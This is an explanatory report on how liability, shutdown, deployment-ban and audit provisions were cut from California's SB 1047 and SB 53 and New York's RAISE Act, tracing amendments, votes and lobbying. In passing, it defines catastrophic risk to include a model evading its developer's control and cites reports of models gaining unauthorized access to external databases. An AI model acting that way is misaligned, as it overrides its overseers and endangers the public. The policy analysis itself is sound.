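# Binding provisions removed from frontier AI bills before enactment in California and New York

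## The bills, the lawmaking steps and the four provisions

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models. California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the rewrite became law in March 2026.

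The laws enacted in California and New York mostly require AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. SB 1047, and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it, would also have limited what a company could do with a dangerous model, and SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit. Majorities in both legislatures supported these rules, but the rules did not become enforceable law. There is some dispute about who removed them, what arguments were used, and whether either state could have enacted a law that kept them. Settling it depends on knowing what each version contained, and when.

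### Frontier models and the harms in view

All of these texts define a frontier model as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough measure of what a model can do. The threshold is ten times the one at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The versions add different conditions to that number. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered a model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million. The RAISE Act had the same cost test when it passed, but it also covered some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation. Both enacted laws drop the cost test and the distilled models. They place most of their duties on large frontier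 developers, which are companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. When SB 53 became law, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that met this definition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

The harms, which SB 1047 called critical harms, kill many people or destroy property on a very large scale. The bill covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, but did not specify how many casualties that meant. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and conduct by a model under little human supervision that would be a serious crime if a person did it. For both of these, $500 million of damage was enough, even without casualties. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The RAISE Act as passed used the same term and set the threshold at one hundred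 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage.

The enacted laws use the term "catastrophic risk" instead. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of the kinds above, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York's rewritten act has the same definition. Both enacted laws therefore set a lower casualty threshold than the RAISE Act did before its rewrite.

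### How a California bill loses text

A California bill can lose text at four stages. In each house, it first goes to the policy committees that handle its subject, which can require amendments as a condition of approval. SB 1047 went through four policy committees.

The bill then goes to the Appropriations Committee, whose formal role is to consider what it would cost the state. The committee places bills on a list called the suspense file and decides on all of them at once. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the Assembly's committee decides in secret, twice a year, which bills go to the full house and which it will hold indefinitely. In August 2025, SB 53 was waiting with 260 other bills. Both of Wiener's bills went on the suspense file in both houses, and all four times the committee released the bill with amendments.

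The third point is the floor, where the full house can still amend a bill before voting on it. If the second house has changed the bill, the first must agree to the changes in a concurrence vote. The governor acts last and can sign or veto a policy bill but cannot edit it. A governor who wants different wording has to get it earlier, by talking to the bill's author. Newsom's office took part in the discussions that preceded SB 53's last amendments.

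Press accounts and official summaries differ on some of the vote counts. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7, but the legislature's action history lists the vote as 59 to 7. The action histories are more reliable, and the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy reproduces them.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives the legislative history of SB 1047. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. It came off the Assembly's suspense file on 15 August, and the Assembly printed further amendments on 19 and 22 August. By then the bill had been through ten amended versions. The Assembly passed the last of them on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate concurred the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override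 requires two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had won there. The history ends with the veto still awaiting consideration.

After the veto, Newsom set up an expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That vote is weak evidence of support for regulating developers, because the bill then covered only whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents by amendment on 8 July.

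The bill reached its strongest form a week later, on 16 July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved it with further amendments that Wiener had accepted. *CalCompute* (2025), the committee's staff analysis for that hearing, lists the amendments, which included yearly third-party audits from 2030 and a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut its model down. The committee's own later paper gives the vote as 10 to 0, but the action history and Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) give it as 9 to 0. Below, "SB 53 (July 2025)" refers to the amended text, printed on 17 July.

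The bill then went to the suspense file on 20 August and emerged on 29 August. New versions on 2 and 5 September together removed the audits that the privacy committee had added in July and cut the maximum penalty. Because the changes were so large and late, the Assembly sent the bill back to that committee, which approved it again, 12 to 1, on 11 September. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate concurred 29 to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

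SB 53, the much lighter bill, did better in the final Assembly vote than SB 1047, with eleven more votes in favour and nine fewer against. Somewhat surprisingly, it did no better in the Senate, where it passed 29 to 8, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. An election fell between the votes on the two bills, so the members voting were not quite the same, but both bills had majorities in both houses.

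### How a New York bill loses text

New York's legislature also amends bills before voting on them, and labels each amended print with a letter. The Assembly version of the RAISE Act dates from 5 March 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Senate version followed on 27 March. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), a bill-tracking page, dates the Senate's print A to 3 June and print B to 10 June. The Senate passed print B on 12 June.

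As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly independent audit, protected whistleblowers, and set penalties as a share of what a developer had spent on computing power. The final print from June, published under the same title (New York State Senate, 2025), has no audit requirement or whistleblower section, and its penalties are fixed sums.

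New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act without audits, but several secondary accounts get this wrong. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm note, lists audits among the provisions that the governor's rewrite removed. The California committee's July analysis also credited the RAISE Act with audits and called them arguably the most significant difference from SB 53, but its footnote links to print A of the Assembly version, which print B had by then replaced. If the analysis describes print A correctly, the audits were removed in the last revision, shortly before passage.

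After passage, New York's procedure differs from California's in two relevant ways. First, the legislature can delay delivering a passed bill to the governor, whose time to decide starts only on delivery. A bill passed in June can therefore wait until December, as the RAISE Act did. Second, the governor can ask for chapter amendments. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor agrees on changes with the sponsor and legislative leaders and signs the original bill, and in return the leaders introduce a second bill that makes the changes. These can be technical, or they can replace most of the text.

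Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025, after negotiating with Bores. Lawmakers introduced the second bill in early January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. It replaces nearly all of the original act, repealing the article that the legislature passed in June and substituting a new one copied mostly from SB 53. The revised act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law.

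The difference in procedure also affects what anyone can know about the cuts. In New York, the governor's negotiation took place between the June text and the March text, so any provision in the first but not the second was removed in that negotiation. In California, SB 53 was cut before the final votes, over a few weeks in which the committee, Wiener, the governor's office and the companies were all involved. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had made each edit and why, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer.

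### The four provisions

Four provisions were removed from these bills before enactment. Each is binding because it limits what a developer may do or subjects the developer to an outside check, whereas the rest of the text requires only disclosure.

Liability with heavy penalties means the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the safety rules and recover sums large enough to hurt it financially. It includes pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders for poor safety practices before any harm has occurred.

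The shutdown duty requires a developer to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown, which means stopping the training and operation of a model and all copies the developer controls. It does not cover copies that others control, such as those they have downloaded and run.

The deployment ban forbids releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In both bills that had it, the ban also covered a company's use of the model in its own business, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

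In the independent audit, an outside party checks each year whether a developer complies with the law or, in SB 53's July version, with its own safety plan. Under SB 1047, the developer had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and show the attorney general the full text on request.

| Provision | SB 1047 (passed 2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (July 2025) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE (passed June 2025) | RAISE (amended March 2026) |
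|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability with heavy penalties | Yes: up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, 30% for repeats; damages; court orders | In part: up to $10 million | No: up to $1 million per violation | Yes: up to $10 million, $30 million for repeats; court orders | No: up to $1 million, $3 million for repeats |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | Disclosure only | No | No | No |
| Deployment ban | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
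| Independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | Yes, from 2030 | No | No (in the bill as introduced) | No |

Only SB 1047 had all four provisions. The RAISE Act had two of them when it reached the governor. SB 53 never contained the deployment ban or a duty to be able to shut a model down. Its July version would have required a developer to explain a decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but left the decision to the developer. Wiener left the ban and the shutdown duty out when he drafted SB 53 after the veto, whereas an amendment struck the audits in September 2025. These two kinds of removal call for different kinds of evidence.

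The penalty figures in the table are equal for a model that only just met SB 1047's $100 million cost test, since ten and thirty per cent of that cost are $10 million and $30 million, the sums in the RAISE Act as passed. SB 1047's percentage penalties would have grown with the cost of the model, but they applied only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The RAISE Act's penalties applied to any breach of its safety duties.

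### Binding as a matter of degree

Despite the noes in the table, both enacted laws require more than paperwork. A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework, its plan for handling catastrophic risk, and must also comply with it. Failure to comply is itself a violation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for it before anyone is harmed. This duty was part of the argument for SB 53 from the summer of 2025 on. "They will be making those public, and then they will have to follow them," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told Bloomberg Law that July.

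How much this binds a company depends on what its framework says. If a framework commits its developer to hold back any model that crosses a certain danger threshold, releasing such a model would breach state law. The framework would then work as a small deployment ban for that company, backed by a penalty of at most $1 million in California. If the framework makes no such commitment, the attorney general has nothing to enforce on that point. The laws list topics that a framework must address, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but they set no level of safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), its analysis of the final bill, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes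 the new version and a justification within thirty days of a material change.

SB 1047 also required developers to write a plan and follow it, but the plan had to meet an outside standard, reasonable care, which is the test in negligence law of what a reasonable person would do in the same position. A court could consider the plan's quality, among other factors, in deciding whether the developer had met that standard, so a company could not satisfy the bill just by following a poor plan.

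One sentence in New York's rewritten act reads like a limit on release. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

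## Three explanations of why the provisions were cut

Sponsors, companies and critics have given three explanations for the cuts. Some say the governors would not have signed stricter bills, and that a weak law does more good than a vetoed bill. Others say the cuts improved the bills, because the provisions were premature or badly designed. Still others blame pressure from AI companies and their investors, and think the provisions could otherwise have become law. Many of the people involved hold more than one of these views.

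### The cuts bought passage

Wiener has defended SB 53 mainly by comparing it with having no law. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, none of its four provisions ever bound a company. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". When he tried again in 2025, he emphasized how little the new bill required. He ended one social media message about the new disclosure duties with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

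Wiener made a similar case to legislators on 11 September 2025, at the bill's last committee hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said that the large AI companies had already promised to take safety steps, and that the bill would only require them to be open about those steps. Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener answered that doing nothing also endangered innovation, because a disaster would bring a strong reaction against the industry. That is a good reason to pass some law, but it would have supported SB 1047 as well as it supported a lighter bill.

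Thomas Woodside co-founded the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that officially co-sponsored SB 53. He gave the San Francisco Public Press a reason to value disclosure laws in their own right, calling transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" and saying of AI that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be".

He starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly a hundred experts. Rules written early, on thin evidence, may be useless or unnecessary, but legislators who wait for strong evidence may act too late. Most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies, and a disclosure law gets some of it out. Safety frameworks show what each company considers adequate, reports at each model's release give the results of its risk assessments, and incident reports and whistleblowers show where the frameworks fail. A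 later legislature can use that record to write more specific duties.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that published safety policies could also help a judge or jury decide what counts as reasonable care. A law that creates no liability for harm could still make a later negligence case easier to win.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the fullest version of the evidence argument. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the Working Group's report, and another of the thirteen authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the Working Group. The people who designed California's approach are thus defending it, but they are frank about its limits. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California still needs stronger outside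 assessment of models, better information on serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could automate AI research.

Supporters of the evidence argument partly concede its weakness, which is that the negotiations that removed binding provisions from SB 53 also reduced the evidence it would produce. The July version made companies report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if the theft could lead to safety risks. The enacted version requires a report only if someone dies or is injured. Contractors, including many of the outside testers who might notice a problem, lost their whistleblower protection. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the state has no authority to review the redactions. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, welcomed the law but warned that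 the narrower incident reporting might make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. Independent audits also produce evidence, so Woodside's argument is a reason to have a disclosure law and, if anything, to have kept the audits in it.

SB 53 also has no mechanism for turning evidence into rules. From January 2027, three state bodies must report to the Legislature every year: the Office of Emergency Services on incidents, the attorney general on whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology on whether to change the law's definitions. Legislators do not have to act on any of the findings. The lack of evidence has also become a weaker reason for restraint. Ziosi et al., writing for Carnegie, note that risks which were hypothetical are now documented, citing models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases.

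The other argument for accepting a weak law is that legislators can build on it. Alex Bores said this when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), he says the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but "merely a first step". The deal did not restore the deployment ban, but he had some grounds for this claim. It required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and created a new state office to oversee them.

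New York also shows how a first law can get in the way of a stronger one. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Bores and Gounardes cited it as proof that "commonsense safeguards on advanced AI are both necessary and possible" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). Singer and Phillips-Robins thought the California law might help the RAISE Act's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match it. Less than three months later, Hochul proposed to replace the whole RAISE Act with SB 53's text. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes an anonymous source who had seen the proposal and said that a law that "was always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling".

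Wiener told a conference in Washington that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SB 53 is a first step. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains that state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can easily return to a subject, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when everyone agrees that it should. A weak state law can be a first step if the legislature comes back to it, but a weak federal law might stay unchanged for a long time, especially if it also stops the states from going further.

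### The cuts made better law

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments, and was the only large AI company to support the bill publicly. It praised the bill for using disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", meaning SB 1047. It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to do less safety testing and publish less about it. If every large developer has to disclose this information, none gains an advantage by withholding it.

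John Bailey made the general argument a year later in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He considers mandated transparency the right place to start with a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". If a statute names a test or safeguard, developers have to use it until the legislature amends the law, even if engineers have found something better. Where engineers do not yet agree on what makes a model safe, legislators would have to pick an answer. A safety framework avoids both problems because the company can revise it as practice improves, and the enforceable rules change with it.

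Commentators with different politics have found this persuasive. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, calls the law a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 because it leaves room for experiments and gives the state the data it needs to deal with new risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across bills in at least five states, on requiring developers to carry out and publish safety frameworks. But support for frameworks doesn't imply opposition to other requirements, since the Illinois and Michigan bills in that group also included audits.

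Hochul objected that the RAISE Act was too vague, whereas Anthropic had objected that SB 1047 was too prescriptive. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, which says the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Both objections could be right, since they concern different bills. But vagueness is usually fixed by adding detail, and the text that replaced the RAISE Act came mostly from a law that sets no particular standards. Hochul's solution was to have developers publish frameworks that follow standardized criteria, which makes the frameworks more specific about what they cover but not about how safe a model has to be.

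The trade associations' objections were partly about design and partly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributes the SB 1047 veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and "not appropriately risk based". In September 2025, the association, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet sent Wiener a joint letter on SB 53. They argued that the rules should depend on how risky a model is, not on the size of its developer, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. The Working Group had given the same warning, so the argument did not only reflect the industry's interests. The three associations also called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days for companies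 to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, gave a different reason. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the rewritten RAISE Act because it largely matched California's law and so reduced the "patchwork" of state rules that companies face. Matching rules do make compliance cheaper. But California could equally have moved towards New York, so this benefit does not explain why the states would settle on California's version.

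The argument about prescriptive rules fits the shutdown requirement much better than the other three provisions. A duty to build in a shutdown capability is a technical mandate, more or less as Anthropic described. The ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk does not specify a technique, the audit requirement lets each company write the plan it is audited against, and a $10 million fine does not become obsolete when models improve. Any good objections to those three provisions would have to rest on other grounds.

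When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. The September amendments had just removed one such power, the attorney general's ability to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough", which suggests that he did not think SB 53 ended up as strong as a good law should be.

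### Industry pressure removed provisions that could have passed

Gounardes has spoken most directly about industry's role. He told City & State New York that technology companies and venture capitalists had been "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". He also told the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that there was "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations with Hochul, and singled out the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. That firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. A separate group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent over $100,000 on digital ads in New York and sent residents text messages against the bill.

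Critics also point out that the RAISE Act was popular. The same article reports polls in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported it, and that 73 of the 79 letters to legislators were in favour. Both houses had passed the bill. On this account, the only serious opposition came from the industry, and the provisions failed because the industry had influence with the governor.

The strongest evidence of industry influence in California is the analysis of SB 53's final version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which stated that "to address opposition concerns" the bill had become narrower "in several significant ways". It listed thirteen changes, including the loss of the audits and the lower maximum penalty. The committee's staff had worked on the stronger July version, so they knew what had changed. The analysis does not identify which company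 or association asked for each change. Gizmodo's *California lawmakers once again challenge Newsom’s tech ties with AI bill*, citing Politico, reports that Wiener reduced the duties of companies with less than $500 million in revenue partly at the industry's request. The trade associations' joint letter complained about the same revenue test, so the industry seems to have been divided over it.

For New York, David Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, compared what the industry wanted with what Hochul proposed. A Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law, and Hochul's draft made that change. But Lapowsky's sources, who had followed the negotiations, said that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording and that Hochul's draft went further than the group had asked. If they are right, the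 governor did more than follow one lobby group's requests, although other groups wanted to stop the bill.

Some supporters of the bills suspect that the industry would have opposed anything. According to Transformer, opponents warned in 2024 that SB 1047's liability rules would hurt small companies, then complained in 2025 about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. Different bills naturally attract different complaints, so the change alone does not prove much. Stronger evidence for Calvin's view came at the September hearing, after the cuts, when the trade associations thanked Wiener for his work but said they still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

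The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, objected to the cuts but still welcomed the law. Its policy researcher Alexandra Tsalidis told the San Francisco Public Press that California had left a dangerous loophole by not requiring companies to report every theft of a model's weights. She also thought even a low fine was worth having, because technology companies are "very transactional" and would have no reason to comply without one. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (Kleinman, 2025), published a few days later, the institute's head of US policy applauded Newsom for signing "this vital legislation".

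New York's sponsors pointed to Europe to show that stricter rules were practical. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, argued that AI companies had undermined their own objections to the RAISE Act by voluntarily signing the European Union's code of practice for AI. This is useful evidence about what companies can do, but much weaker evidence about what Hochul would have signed. The claim that industry pressure defeated a passable bill requires evidence on both points.

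A more basic difficulty with this explanation is that the effect of lobbying is much harder to document than the lobbying itself. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions", and the RAISE Act's supporters raised money for Hochul too, including about $250,000 at an event that Bores co-hosted. In California, Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill it endorsed. The records that might settle the matter are not public. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that a legislative committee released letters from dozens of organizations but withheld its direct communications with Wiener and his staff, under an exemption that allowed but did not require it to do so.

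### Where the explanations agree and where they part

All three explanations can be true of the same cut. Suppose a trade association notices a real drafting flaw in a provision and reports it to the governor's office. The governor's staff then tell the sponsor that the bill will not survive with the provision in it, and the sponsor saves the bill by removing the provision.

Something like this may well have happened in California. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that in late August Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry while also trying to win over the governor. At the September hearing, Adam Billen of Encode said that the final amendments came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested parties, answered "good faith concerns" and brought the bill closer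 to the Working Group's recommendations. His account is consistent with bargaining, lobbying and improvement all at once, but it does not fit the removal of the audit requirement. The committee's staff noted that this requirement had been in line with the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation, so striking it moved the bill further from the experts' advice.

The explanations also concern slightly different things. If the cuts were needed to pass the bills, that would explain why the sponsors agreed to them, while industry pressure would explain why anyone demanded them. The claim that the cuts made better law is about the result, and it could be true even if nobody involved was thinking about good law. Gounardes can therefore describe the New York deal as a pragmatic compromise and complain about the lobbying behind it without contradicting himself.

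There are still four questions on which the three camps have to disagree, and the answers may differ from one provision to the next.

It is much harder to argue that the law is better without a provision if the provision was workable, meaning that a competent company could have complied with it and a court could have told whether the company had. If the provision was unworkable, critics of the industry are regretting the loss of something that legislators should have rewritten anyway.

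If the governor would have signed the bill with the provision still in it, the sponsors gained nothing by cutting it. If the governor would have refused, the cut allowed the bill to become law, but the reason for the objection still matters. Refusing because a duty is badly drafted supports a different explanation than refusing because donors are unhappy.

One test of whether a provision had to be cut is whether it could pass in another state, or later in the same state. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires yearly outside audits of the leading AI companies. The audits begin in January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An audit requirement therefore does not prevent every bill from becoming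 law. It may still have done so in California ten months earlier, and Illinois had two existing laws to copy from. Showing that the other three provisions could pass would require a separate example for each.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 turns into law what major companies already claim to do. If the provisions cut from the bills would mostly have done the same, the sponsors gave up little to get their laws passed. They gave up much more if, without those provisions, a company can legally release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous.

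## Liability and penalties before harm occurs

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue an AI company for failing to take reasonable care against catastrophic risks. Wiener narrowed that power in August 2024 in response to critics, and later left the duty of care out of SB 53. The laws enacted in California and New York still allow fines, but negotiations in 2025 cut the maximum by 90 per cent in each state.

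### A duty of care towards strangers

The final text of California's SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to put appropriate safeguards in place before release. The developer owed this duty even to people with whom it had no contract, which would include most victims of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. The duty covered misuse by other people if the model had "materially enabled" the harm.

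Under SB 1047, harm did not count if the model had only provided information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's model.

The bill listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had been careful enough: how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None was conclusive. The comparison would have put pressure on companies with weaker plans, but it would have achieved little if the whole industry was careless.

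The attorney general could ask a court to impose fines on a developer that broke the rules, award damages (including punitive damages) and order the developer to change its conduct. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to the model's users. A court could hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had arranged their corporate structure to escape liability.

SB 1047 did not give victims a new right to sue. Only the attorney general could have enforced its safety duties, although employees could have asked a court to stop retaliation for whistleblowing. Victims would still have had to rely on California's general negligence law, which the bill left in place. The bill also did not impose strict liability, which requires whoever causes certain kinds of harm to pay for it even if they were careful.

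Wiener and his opponents disagreed about how much this added to existing law. In July 2024, Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz that developers were already liable. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that contracts govern most software use, and that California courts generally bar negligence claims for purely financial losses in such cases. That may be true of customers, but it hardly applies to a stranger injured in an attack. The firm had a better case about remedies, since ordinary negligence law does not let a state official collect a tenth of the cost of a training run. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) is closer to Wiener's view, and argues that the bill largely clarified what reasonable care means for frontier developers.

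### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Until August 2024, the California bill would have let the attorney general seek a fine before any harm occurred. The 3 July version allowed fines for any violation from January 2026 on, of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. But a judge could order a company to modify, shut down or delete a model only if it had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk.

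The bill had worked this way since the spring. A March version used the same percentages but applied them to the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). By July the bill counted only the cost of computing power, so the maximum fines had already fallen somewhat.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and offered to support the bill in return for a long list of changes. Anthropic agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", its term for the state setting standards for safety plans and suing companies whose plans fell short, even if nothing had gone wrong.

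Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew what the standards should be. Its own safety plan, the first in the industry, was less than a year old. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months on the plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong things, and companies would then spend money on compliance that made nobody safer.

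Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would have no say in its contents. If shortcomings in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. It argued that the laptop's manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this, whereas a developer can in principle train a model to refuse. The company thought even people who doubted the risks could accept this arrangement, since a developer who did not believe in them could ignore them "at their own peril".

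Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could still have acted before harm occurred against a company that failed to publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

Liability is a weak deterrent when the possible harm is very large, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could contribute to a disaster costing $20 billion or to one costing $400 billion. It would lose everything either way, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance might help if insurers charged careless companies more. Fines for unsafe practice avoid the problem more directly, because a company can afford them and must pay them before a disaster happens.

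Anthropic's worry about prescriptive rules had some basis in the July text. The bill itself named no particular test or safeguard, but it would have created an office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance and standards, which could include more specific requirements under the developers' duties. Developers would have had to consider that guidance.

### The August 2024 amendments

The Appropriations Committee released the bill on 15 August with amendments that Wiener had agreed to. Nathan Calvin, who later spoke for Encode, was then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained each change and said that the changes followed conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin did not say who had asked for which change, but many of them closely match Anthropic's letter.

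| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Did Wiener adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Mostly: fines only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders for any violation |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count towards reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its work |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | In part: the bill no longer named deletion or shutdown as a remedy |
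| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Cover a fine-tuned (further trained) model only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | In part: $10 million |
| Drop identity checks on cloud computing customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees | No |

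Anthropic was only one reason for the changes to enforcement. In June, before Anthropic's letter arrived, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a commitment from Wiener to keep working on those provisions, so some revision was already likely.

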